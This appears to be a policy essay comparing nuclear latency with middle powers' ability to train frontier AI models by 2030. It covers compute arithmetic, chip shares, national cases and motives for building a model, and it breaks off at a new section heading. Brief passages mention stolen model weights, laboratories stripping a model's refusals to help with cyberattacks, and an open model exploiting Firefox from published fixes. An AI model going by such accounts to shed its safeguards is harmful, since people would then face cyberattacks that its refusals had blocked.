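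The length of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, divided by the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ operations and the state has 27,500 chips, as many as Japan's Noetra project plans for its cluster, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The run would take about six weeks. But developers carry out many experiments before the final run, and a first-time team would probably waste some attempts, so preparation could easily take up the year allowed in the definition.

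Securing electricity can be the slowest part of building a data center, though money can speed it up. In 2024 xAI, the American company that makes the Grok models, got 100,000 Nvidia chips running in Memphis about four months after starting work. It used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines.

Engineers matter because part of what they know is not written down. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat counts such tacit knowledge as an ingredient of nuclear latency, and it is surely an ingredient of latent AI capability too. Someone has to notice that a training run is going wrong, work out why, and keep thousands of chips working together as some of them fail. A state can also lose this knowledge quickly, because twenty experienced engineers, unlike an enrichment plant, can leave for jobs in California.

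The leading companies keep many of their latest improvements secret, so a team relying on published methods may need far more computation to reach the same level, or may not reach it.

Weights are the most unusual ingredient because a state can do more with a stolen model than run it. It can also use the model to write training data and help with research, and so build its own model sooner. In Feiveson's terms, stolen weights would give a state high intensity, but the scope of what it could do would depend on how many copies it had the chips to run.

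### Data centres that can change purpose

Used fuel from a nuclear power station has to go through a reprocessing plant before it can supply material for a bomb, and inspectors can watch that plant. AI has no such separate step. The chips that run a model for customers can also train one if the connections between them are fast enough. Even loosely connected chips are useful for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which many copies of a model attempt tasks and the developer adjusts the weights according to the results. Generating those attempts is much like running the model for customers.

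Latent capability in AI is cheap to acquire and hard to interpret, because a data centre earns money from banks, hospitals and software companies, which is reason enough to build one. Of the 32 countries that Whitlark and Mehta count as having had latent nuclear capability, only five never had a weapons programme, so an enrichment plant was a reason for suspicion. Enrichment plants were also expensive and unpopular abroad, and a government that built one was probably serious about keeping the option of a bomb.

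Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison. Power Systems Design's *Nuclear Energy Programs do not Increase Likelihood of Proliferation, Dartmouth Study Finds* (2017) reports that, from 1954 to 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The number of data centres in a country would probably be an equally poor guide to whether its government wants a frontier model.

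The lack of a separate step also makes it harder for a state to promise restraint credibly. Japan can invite inspectors to account for its plutonium, but South Korea would have no established inspection system to join if it wanted to prove that its chips were not training a frontier model. In Volpe's terms, the threat would be easy to make and the assurance hard to give, so latency may bring leverage only within a narrow range. The leverage also exists only if Washington or Beijing minds the state having its own model.

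### A threshold that moves

The strongest reason to distrust the analogy is that the threshold for building a bomb is fixed, while the threshold for frontier AI moves. The 10 kilograms of plutonium in Feiveson's estimate would still be enough for a bomb today. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so a country that stores it and does nothing else remains close to a weapon.

A country cannot stay close to the frontier just by storing chips. Suppose it could match the best models with a two-month training run, and the computation needed to match them with its current methods triples every year. If it buys no chips and learns no new methods, the run would take six months after one year and eighteen months after two. By then the country would no longer have a latent capability, even though it would still have all its chips and knowledge.

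The objection is weaker if the worry is that a country will build a model with a particular ability. As researchers publish better methods, any fixed level of performance takes less computation to reach. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a run that would take the idle country eighteen months now would take six months next year and two the year after. So the same country could fall behind the leaders while getting closer to a model that can, for example, design a dangerous pathogen or do AI research unaided.

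As a middle power falls behind the frontier, a great power has less reason to fear domination, but it still has reason to fear an accident or misuse, because a model two years behind may already be dangerous enough to cause serious harm.

Nuclear thresholds also shift somewhat. The amount of plutonium in a first bomb hardly changes, but the force a country needs does, so Feiveson made the minimum depend on each state's strategic situation. A few crude bombs might frighten a neighbour but do little against a superpower with good air defences. Still, a state's status as a frontier AI entrant can lapse, whereas nuclear status does not lapse in the same way, so any statement that a state has entered frontier AI needs a date.

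### Hosting, fine-tuning and waiting

The best evidence that a state has entered frontier AI is a model near the frontier that its own people trained on chips it controls, though a state could have this ability before it shows anyone the model. Three kinds of state are hard to classify.

If an American company ran a huge data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would not have entered frontier AI, because the company would decide what the chips did and could withdraw its staff and software. Japan was in a similar position in 1972, when others had rights over plutonium on its soil. How much control outsiders keep depends on the terms of the arrangement. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use, and Feiveson estimated that the reactor could have made 80 kilograms of plutonium. In 1974 India used plutonium from that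 reactor in its first nuclear test.

The Emirati government could also seize the data centre. It would then have the chips but perhaps not the engineers, spare parts or software updates, so it would have a latent capability at best. Washington would have good warning, since the American operator sees what customers run and would know if it were expelled. Beijing would see a large data centre but might not know whether the model running there was American or Emirati.

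Suppose an Indian laboratory fine-tunes an open Chinese model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data so that it does particular jobs better. India has not entered frontier AI by doing this. Most of the model's ability came from the Chinese developer, and if that developer stopped publishing its weights, India would be stuck with the last published version. A useful test is whether the laboratory could make the next model on its own. The answer is less clear if the laboratory adds so much training that its version clearly beats the original, because it is then doing a good part of what a frontier developer does.

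A deterring power could observe very little of a laboratory's work to adapt a public model. Downloading public weights is ordinary behaviour, and fine-tuning can take a few dozen chips for a few days. Experts can often tell which model the laboratory started from if it publishes the result, but if it keeps the result secret, there may be nothing to find. The adapted model could still be dangerous, for example if the laboratory had removed its refusals to help with cyberattacks. A state can therefore acquire a harmful capability without entering frontier AI, and threats aimed at large training projects would not cover it.

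The last case is a state such as South Korea with enough chips of its own and engineers who have trained large models, but no frontier project. Its capability is latent. If it could build a frontier model within months and others know this, it is also a threshold state. It has not entered, because nobody has yet put the parts together and shown that they work. Japan is in the same position with nuclear weapons, except that South Korea would have to keep buying chips and retaining its engineers to maintain its capability.

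Foreign governments could observe the data centres, the chip orders and probably the names of the leading engineers. They would have trouble seeing the decision to start building a frontier model, and would have to infer it from indirect signs such as cloud customers losing capacity, engineers leaving their usual projects, or sudden secrecy. If Washington waited for the final training run to start, it might have only weeks to respond. If it treated having the chips and engineers as the offence, it would be threatening any country with a large cloud industry. A workable threat would have to name some step in between, such as moving most of the country's chips onto one training run, and Washington would need a way to tell when Seoul had taken it.

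## Which middle powers could train frontier models by 2030

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity acquired worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate, puts the US share of capacity acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent.

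Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory, so Epoch AI can track many of them through customs records. It adds the chips that China makes for itself, and measures both the number of chips and their computing capacity. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips, but a smaller share of computing capacity because it relies more on weaker chips.

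Chips shipped to a middle power may not stay there, and customs records miss some of what smugglers move. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The records also show where a chip went but not who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is abroad. An American company's data centre near London raises Britain's share but does little to help a British government that wants its own model. Liu and Turobov (2026) likewise argue in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not control any given part of the supply chain just because the firm is headquartered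 in its country or the work happens there.

Analysts add up different AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites running or under construction in July 2026 total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, with roughly 8 million outside the United States and China. If middle-power governments controlled all 8 million, they would have enough for several frontier projects.

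Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that new capacity doubles every nine months, so the world adds about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. A country has to increase its purchases at that rate just to keep its share.

### What one training run requires

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 90 days. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 4×10¹⁴ useful ones. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips is then:

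10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶) ≈ 32,000

At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million to $210 million. The chips and the equipment around them would draw about 45 megawatts, less than half the capacity of many commercial data centres under construction. About 13,000 newer chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would be enough, and every country in this comparison could afford them.

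A run of this size can also produce a very good model. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. One commenter in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more.

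A country with 32,000 chips cannot necessarily enter frontier AI. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic can train a strong model with relatively few operations because it has already used far more on research into how to do it. A newcomer that used the same 10²⁶ operations with published methods would get a weaker model.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The example run would take about 2 per cent of that. The rest has to cover experiments, failed runs, the next generation of models, and inference, which means running finished models for customers and staff. Experiments are especially important because *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI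 progress to better algorithms, and developers need compute to test new algorithms.

The low figure for a single run would weaken a deterrence policy in which a great power watches for enormous clusters and threatens only the states that build them. Thirteen thousand modern chips fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. As backslashN argues about international agreements, a rule that relies on monitoring big clusters loses much of its value if dangerous models can come from smaller ones.

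### France, Britain and Israel

A country that wants a large new site by 2030 has little time left. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major data centre takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. A site approved in December 2026 would open in late 2028 in the Emirates, in late 2029 in Britain and in the spring of 2030 in South Korea. The estimates are rough medians and exclude early planning and the search for land.

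France is the strongest European candidate because it has both electricity and a company, Mistral, that trains large models. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and exports a surplus, and the government has picked out sites where developers can build data centers quickly. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. In December 2025 the company released Mistral Large 3, trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If those chips ran for 90 days at the speed assumed above, they would perform around 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the example run. Mistral compared the model mainly with open Chinese models, which suggests it saw them as its main competition.

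Mistral and Nvidia announced a French cluster of 18,000 newer chips in 2025. A larger campus near Paris, backed partly by an Abu Dhabi fund, is supposed to exceed one gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that even France's gigawatt-scale plans will at best match what the leading companies built years earlier. Money is the bigger problem, since the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 would cover less than three weeks of Anthropic's current compute spending.

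Britain may have more people who know how to train frontier models than any other middle power, but many of them work for Google DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by the American company Alphabet. The British government's best-known AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the speed in the example, it would need about a year and a half to complete 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing else. Much larger sites are planned in Britain, mostly to serve American companies.

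No British-owned company has a general-purpose language model near the frontier. Britain could probably assemble a team to build one if it paid well enough, but some British projects have waited ten years or more for additional grid power. The government has promised to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030, from a base of a few thousand chips. That would allow several runs like the one in the example, though a leading company would still have far more computing power.

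Israel also has excellent engineers but little compute under its own control. Its government chose Nebius, a Dutch-registered cloud company, to build a national supercomputer with about 4,000 Nvidia chips. AI21 Labs, Israel's best-known developer of language models, released Jamba 1.5 in 2024 but has not competed with the leading labs. Israel's grid has few connections to neighbouring countries, and a data centre drawing several gigawatts would use a large share of the country's peak supply. An Israeli project would make more sense as a small, secret effort to adapt or improve an existing model than as an attempt to compete on data centre capacity.

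### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirates can build faster than any other country in the comparison. Officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, and state investment funds can pay for large sites without waiting for customers. In 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The developers scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026.

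Some 2025 rankings counted such planned sites as existing capacity and therefore placed the Gulf states far too high. Even the finished part would count mostly as hosting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, however, that a host government can tax, inspect and regulate a site, and press its operator to work with local partners. The American chips also come with conditions.

The Emirates do have their own model developers. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud in 2023, using roughly 4×10²⁴ operations, and the model was briefly among the best open models. Emirati researchers have since released others, including K2 Think, which they built on an open Chinese model. Abu Dhabi can hire capable people, but it has produced good smaller models and has not stayed near the frontier.

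War is another difficulty. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the Gulf in 2026, and Iran's military has threatened the site in Abu Dhabi. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, the Emirates rank first of ten places to build a data centre, but fall to sixth if a long war delays construction by a year and raises costs. The model covers commercial returns, and a government might build even if those were poor, but foreign engineers might not come.

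Saudi Arabia has similar advantages but less experience. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, was founded in 2025 with plans for about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, including a large site for xAI. In November 2025, the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each for Humain and G42. Either allocation would be more than enough for the example run. Saudi Arabia's best-known models, called ALLaM, focus on Arabic, and the developers built some early versions on Meta's weights.

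Cheap energy gives a country only a modest cost advantage in AI computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in AI computing across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware is most of the cost and its price is much the same everywhere. The model concerns countries that want to sell computing abroad. For Gulf states building for their own use, the ability to build quickly and absorb losses is more useful than cheap energy.

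### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea has the broadest industrial base of the eight. Samsung and SK Hynix make the advanced memory that AI chips need, and several domestic companies have trained large models from scratch. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), making it similar in size to some leading open Chinese models. However, in 2026 Brookings rated the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones.

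In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. The government was to get about 50,000, while Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would take most of the rest, partly for use in factories and cars. As of June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major AI cluster operating in South Korea. Part of the reason is the electricity grid, where one transmission line from the east coast to Seoul is eight years late.

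The Nvidia order also shows how quickly a large purchase shrinks as a share of the world total. The chips would be equivalent to roughly 650,000 H100s, about 1.5 per cent of that total in mid-2026. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would fall to around 0.04 per cent by mid-2030. Shortages of power or money may well slow the growth, but even at half that pace a single purchase would not keep South Korea near the front for long.

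Japan has money and strong engineering, but fewer teams that have done very large training runs. The Noetra project's planned 27,500 chips would be enough for the example run, and the Japanese government has planned about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) of support for domestic AI over five years. But the Japanese technology investor SoftBank has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. That money helps fund frontier AI but gives the Japanese government no control over the models.

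India has many software engineers but relatively few chips. Its public AI programme, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, had made about 38,000 chips available by the end of 2025. These chips are of several types, belong to different cloud companies, and serve many start-ups, universities and agencies at subsidised prices, so gathering them for one training run would be difficult and unpopular. Sarvam, a start-up the programme supports, presented a 105-billion-parameter model in early 2026 that does well in Indian languages, which is a different aim from matching the best American systems.

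Construction in India is cheap but unpredictable. The data centre company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land. If India could cut a year from its usual schedule, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. Reliance and other Indian conglomerates could pay for much larger sites, though they would probably sell the capacity to foreign customers.

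### Three thresholds for 2030

A state could aim to match the late-2026 frontier by 2030, to stay a fixed distance behind the leaders, or to reach the frontier in 2030. These goals differ enormously in cost.

Matching the 2026 frontier later is the easiest goal because old capabilities get cheaper. The American think tank CNAS forecast in 2024 that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is roughly fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years, which would reduce the cost of a $200 million run to about $3 million near the end of 2029. The forecast is old, and a country without the leaders' secret methods would pay more. But even if the run cost $50 million, a shortage of competent people would be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

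For the second goal, suppose a state wants to stay one year behind a company like Anthropic, which now spends at a rate of almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. You finds that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, so a year ago it was about $10 billion. A follower could spend less, because it can skip some dead ends and need not serve millions of customers. If it needed only a quarter of what the leader spent a year earlier, then at the same growth rate it would have to spend about $2.5 billion in 2026, $10 billion in 2027 and $40 billion in 2028, which is close to South Korea's entire defence budget.

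This calculation assumes that the leaders keep accelerating, but they may not be able to. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of world AI compute in 2025. They could therefore grow by taking capacity from other uses, but once they have taken most of it, they can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that AI investment already approaches $1 trillion a year and could not speed up much further without dramatic economic changes. A slowdown among the leaders would help followers more than any subsidy the followers could plausibly afford.

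The third goal is probably out of reach for any middle power acting alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest machine in 2030 would draw nine gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars if the trends it found continued. Nine gigawatts is about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the best model of 2030 may not need the largest machine for its final training run. But the companies that own such machines can try far more ideas than anyone else, so a smaller rival would have to be much better at choosing experiments to compete.

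The table gives rough judgements of each country's chances, assuming that it can keep buying American chips and works without foreign partners.

| Country | Matches the late-2026 frontier by 2030 | Stays about a year behind | Reaches the 2030 frontier | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Very likely | Possible | Very unlikely | Money |
| Britain | Likely | Possible | Very unlikely | American ownership of its best laboratory, slow grid |
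| UAE | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Control over chips, few experienced engineers |
| Saudi Arabia | About even | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Few experienced engineers, control over chips |
| South Korea | Very likely | Possible | Very unlikely | Electricity grid |
| Japan | Likely | Possible | Very unlikely | Few experienced teams |
| India | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Money, scattered chips |
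| Israel | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Chips and electricity |

"Possible" here means the country has the resources but no current plan on the necessary scale. For example, France would have to multiply its spending, and the Emirates would have to reserve a large part of the Abu Dhabi campus for an Emirati laboratory.

### Whether the field could reopen

The main argument against middle powers training frontier models by 2030 is that computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. Dror Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's database of notable models attributes nearly all of the estimated training compute to those two countries. The database is selective and includes only models with a compute estimate, so it may miss some national projects, though hardly any large enough to change that result. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that all of Europe's major publicly reported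 AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. They conclude that democracies should pool their strengths, and think even the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

Katja Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Chatham House, 2026) questions the assumption that other countries have little chance of catching up. Governments now worry more about depending on foreign technology, and defence spending has reached levels last seen in the early Cold War. As armed forces spend more on AI, Chatham House expects that some of the money could reach the wider industry and help smaller countries' products achieve the scale they have lacked. Defence ministries can also be patient customers, since they may prefer a somewhat worse model that no foreign company can switch off.

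This is a good reason to expect more capable national AI industries, but a weaker reason to expect new entrants at the frontier. France's defence budget for 2026 is about €57 billion, and most of it pays for soldiers, ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons. If a tenth went to AI, the sum would be large for Mistral but well below what one leading American company spends on compute. Armies also mostly want models that can run on a drone or a headquarters server, and those can be much smaller than frontier models.

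The two sides disagree less once we separate the thresholds for a frontier model. In 2024, CNAS expected rising costs to leave a few companies at the frontier while existing capabilities spread quickly. The pessimists are probably right about who will have the best model in 2030, and the optimists are probably right about how many countries will by then have a model that would have led the world in 2026.

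Better algorithms could help middle powers catch up or leave them further behind, depending on who learns of them. When a developer publishes a method that halves the cost of training, every follower benefits, but keeping it secret extends the developer's lead. Engineers who change jobs spread some secrets anyway, which gives Britain and Israel an advantage, since many of their citizens work in the leading laboratories.

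Any country can already get strong capabilities from open-weight models. Bogaart and colleagues describe tests in which GLM 5.3, an openly available Chinese model, broke into six recent versions of Firefox by working backwards from published security fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Any of the eight countries could run such a model now. Stealing a closed model would give them stronger capabilities, but only for a while.

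AI that does AI research is the hardest change to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the relevant abilities of public models are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. If such models can replace experienced engineers, the Gulf states' shortage of engineers, their most obvious handicap, would no longer hold them back, because they could run thousands of copies on chips they already have. But the leaders would have better models and many more chips to run them on. Automation could therefore help the Emirates catch up with France while both fall further behind the United States.

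So many chips pass through Taiwan that an interruption in supply would hurt nearly every country at once. Countries would have to rely on the chips they had already installed, which would entrench the American lead. If the United States cut off only one country, that country could turn to China, but Chinese factories have few chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, which gives it something to bargain with that the other seven countries lack.

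## Why a state would build its own: security, domestic politics and prestige

A country that could train a frontier model by 2030 must also want to, and its reasons affect whether a threat or an offer could change its mind. In the 1990s most American officials and scholars believed that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, accepted that this explains most cases but argued that domestic politics and prestige explain others better.

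### Three explanations for the bomb

In the security model, no higher authority protects states from one another, so a state whose rival gets the bomb must build its own or rely on an ally's. Pakistan is the standard case. It lost a war to India in 1971, began a weapons programme the next year, and continued it after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Israel also fits the model, though it feared conventional armies rather than a rival's bomb. In 1964 Rostow judged Israel's motive "almost uniquely military", because Israeli leaders worried that an Arab attack would move too fast for Western help to arrive in time.

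The security model is less convincing if a government decides to build before the threat appears, if other states facing the same threat do not build, or if the armed forces have no say. Sagan complains that scholars often skip these checks. They start from a decision to build, assume a threat caused it, and look for that threat. They also rely on leaders' stated motives, although leaders have an incentive to claim that they acted in the national interest.

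In the domestic politics model, the bomb benefits particular people inside the state, whether or not it makes the state safer. Scientists want money and interesting work, parts of the armed forces want a larger role, and politicians want votes. They can point to a foreign threat to argue for building the bomb.

Sagan's main case is India, whose bomb was more than a response to China's. After China's test in 1964, Indian officials argued over what to do, and India neither started a crash programme nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Prime Minister Shastri opposed weapons but agreed to preparatory work on a "peaceful" explosive. Bhabha's successor then stopped that work.

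Indira Gandhi and a few advisers and scientists made the final decision to hold India's 1974 nuclear test. The defence minister reportedly heard of it only ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Gandhi's government was struggling with a recession, riots and a rail strike at the time. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since Gandhi never explained the decision to the scientists. Evidence against the domestic model would include military plans for using the weapon, agreement among officials with opposed interests, and a programme that survived after its backers lost power. India's later arsenal has outlasted many changes of government, so it has probably had wider support than one group of scientists could give it.

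In the norms model, a state builds the bomb because its leaders believe a modern or important state should have one. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to the national airlines of small, poor countries, which governments founded for the same reason rather than as a cost-effective way to travel.

France is the standard case for prestige. The stated purpose of its five-year plan of 1951 was to ensure that in ten years France would "still be an important country". The government began secret weapons research in December 1954 and found money for a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, to which many accounts trace the French bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced French troops out of Egypt, and Britain had to withdraw as well, although it already had the bomb. West Germany and Italy faced the same Soviet army and had as much reason to doubt American protection,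 but they did not build a bomb.

Prestige is an unlikely motive for a state that hides its weapon, as Israel does, or gives it up as soon as a threat passes. In the French case, Rostow suspected that officials privately valued having a weapon that West Germany could not match, which would make the bomb partly a response to an old rival.

*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, objects that security concerns themselves shape domestic politics and norms. This is plausible for India, where Bhabha's lobbying would have been much less persuasive without a Chinese bomb. But the objection also makes the security model harder to test, because almost anyone who wants funding for weapons will cite a threat, whatever their motive.

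What counts as prestigious can change. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, partly because keeping them would have associated it with Iraq and North Korea. Training a frontier AI model carries no comparable stigma, and a government that does so can expect praise.

### What each motive means for a threat

Suppose the United States warns South Korea not to train a frontier model. If South Korea wants the model because it fears North Korean hackers, an American promise of equally good AI to defend itself could remove the need for the model. A threat could also work, by making it more dangerous to build the model than to go without it. But if South Korea mainly fears that the United States will abuse its control over AI, an American threat would confirm that fear.

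A threat can make a prestige project more attractive to a government that wants to show its independence. Such a government can hardly give in to a foreign power in public, and defying a superpower is one way to show independence. Rostow and Sagan both suggested offering another source of status instead of making threats, such as a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

Foreign threats may not deter a programme built for domestic reasons, because the head of a laboratory gets the budget while exporters suffer the sanctions. Threats work better when the people they would hurt have political power. In Argentina and Brazil, new civilian governments dropped their nuclear programmes with support from banks and exporters that wanted access to foreign markets. South Korea is unusual because the SK group both builds a national AI model and sells memory chips to American firms. A threat to those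 sales would directly hurt one of the project's main backers.

Some remedies conflict. Sagan noted that an American nuclear guarantee reassures an ally but also shows everyone that important states rely on nuclear weapons. Washington has a similar problem with AI, because the more it treats its best models as strategic assets, the more other governments conclude that they need their own. In August 2026 Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice science minister, cited this behaviour by leading countries when explaining why Seoul might aim higher, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

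### South Korea and Israel

South Korean officials have explained and revised their plans in public, so their motives are easier to study than those of most governments. In June 2025 the government announced a tournament among companies to build a national model, aiming for about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

The organisers cared a great deal about where each model came from. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that officials disqualified Naver for using image and audio components from the Chinese company Alibaba. Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff, was also eliminated in August 2026. Its model had the best benchmark scores of the four remaining entries, but expert reviewers and test users ranked it last. Some reviewers reportedly worried that foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad,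 although the rules required every team to publish its model.

The tournament looks more like industrial policy than a response to an enemy, with benefits for large companies and for politicians who can show voters a result. A government that feared an enemy would presumably have found some way to keep its strongest team. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that services built on the domestic models will open to the public in December. Status matters too. SK Telecom (2025) presented its entry as a step towards making South Korea one of the top three AI powers.

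The security motive became much stronger in 2026. In July, after Washington briefly cut off foreign access to the best American models, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a domestic cybersecurity model by the end of the year (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public money and gave national security needs as one reason (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

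But the tournament began a year before the cut-off, so the cut-off cannot have caused it, just as the Suez crisis of 1956 cannot have caused a French decision made in 1954. Most likely, industrial interests started South Korea's effort and fear of dependence enlarged it.

A sceptic could say that officials needed a new argument because the old target was getting harder to reach. In August the best Korean model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 63 for the leading American one. The government has kept the tournament going alongside the frontier project, even though some experts think the two duplicate each other. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) attributes this partly to a fear of undermining the companies and skills that the tournament had built. Programmes with an established constituency often survive in this way, as the domestic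 politics model would predict.

Israel's case for its own AI is more plainly military. In 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, its signals intelligence agency, had built an Arabic language model from intercepted Palestinian communications. Later that year Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance. The withdrawal gave Israeli planners a concrete reason to want systems that no foreign company can switch off.

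Israel's published budget looks more like support for an important export industry. The national AI programme has about 1 billion shekels (under $300 million) for the years to 2027, mostly for research, training and shared computing. This motive can coexist with a security one, because an intelligence agency with its own data may get most of what it needs from a model well behind the frontier.

### France and India

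France's AI policy resembles its nuclear policy in some ways. In 2025 President Macron urged people to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The state investment bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral, and the armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. Prestige probably explains this support better than security or domestic politics, because French leaders say a national AI champion helps keep France an independent power.

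France's public spending on AI does not quite match its leaders' rhetoric. Most of the €109 billion of AI investment that Macron announced in February 2025 was to come from private and foreign investors, largely for data centres. Under de Gaulle, the state funded the nuclear bomb itself. If French leaders cared as much about a frontier model as de Gaulle did about the bomb, they would probably fund one with public money.

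The security explanation for France is that it fears dependence on Washington, and the military agreement supports this. The domestic explanation is that Mistral has political allies. Cédric O, a former digital minister, became an adviser to the company and a shareholder, and argued against strict European rules for AI models. The French government also opposed those rules in 2023, but any French government would have had reasons to protect the country's only serious contender.

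The IndiaAI Mission, India's public AI programme, fits the domestic politics model best because it spreads its resources widely. A government that expected a frontier model to keep it safe would concentrate its chips on one or two teams. The 2024 budget gave about 44 per cent to computing and 19 per cent to the centre that develops models, and divided the rest among training, start-ups, data and applications. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government has chosen 20 model proposals and granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million chip-hours. That total is less than a seventh of the roughly 69 million chip-hours needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run described earlier.

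When Indian officials launched the Chariot-1 models in November 2026, they stressed the country's many languages, as Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports. This is a reasonable public purpose for India building its own models, because foreign companies have less reason to serve the smaller languages well.

The rival explanation, security, has gained ground. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government began planning domestically controlled infrastructure after the American cut-off. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) reports that in November two state-backed start-ups released models that run on computers with no internet connection. Such models suit defence and intelligence work. But one of the start-ups, Soket AI, raised only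 $27 million in a funding round led by the IndiaAI Mission, so this is still far from a national effort to reach the frontier.

### The Gulf states and the commercial motive

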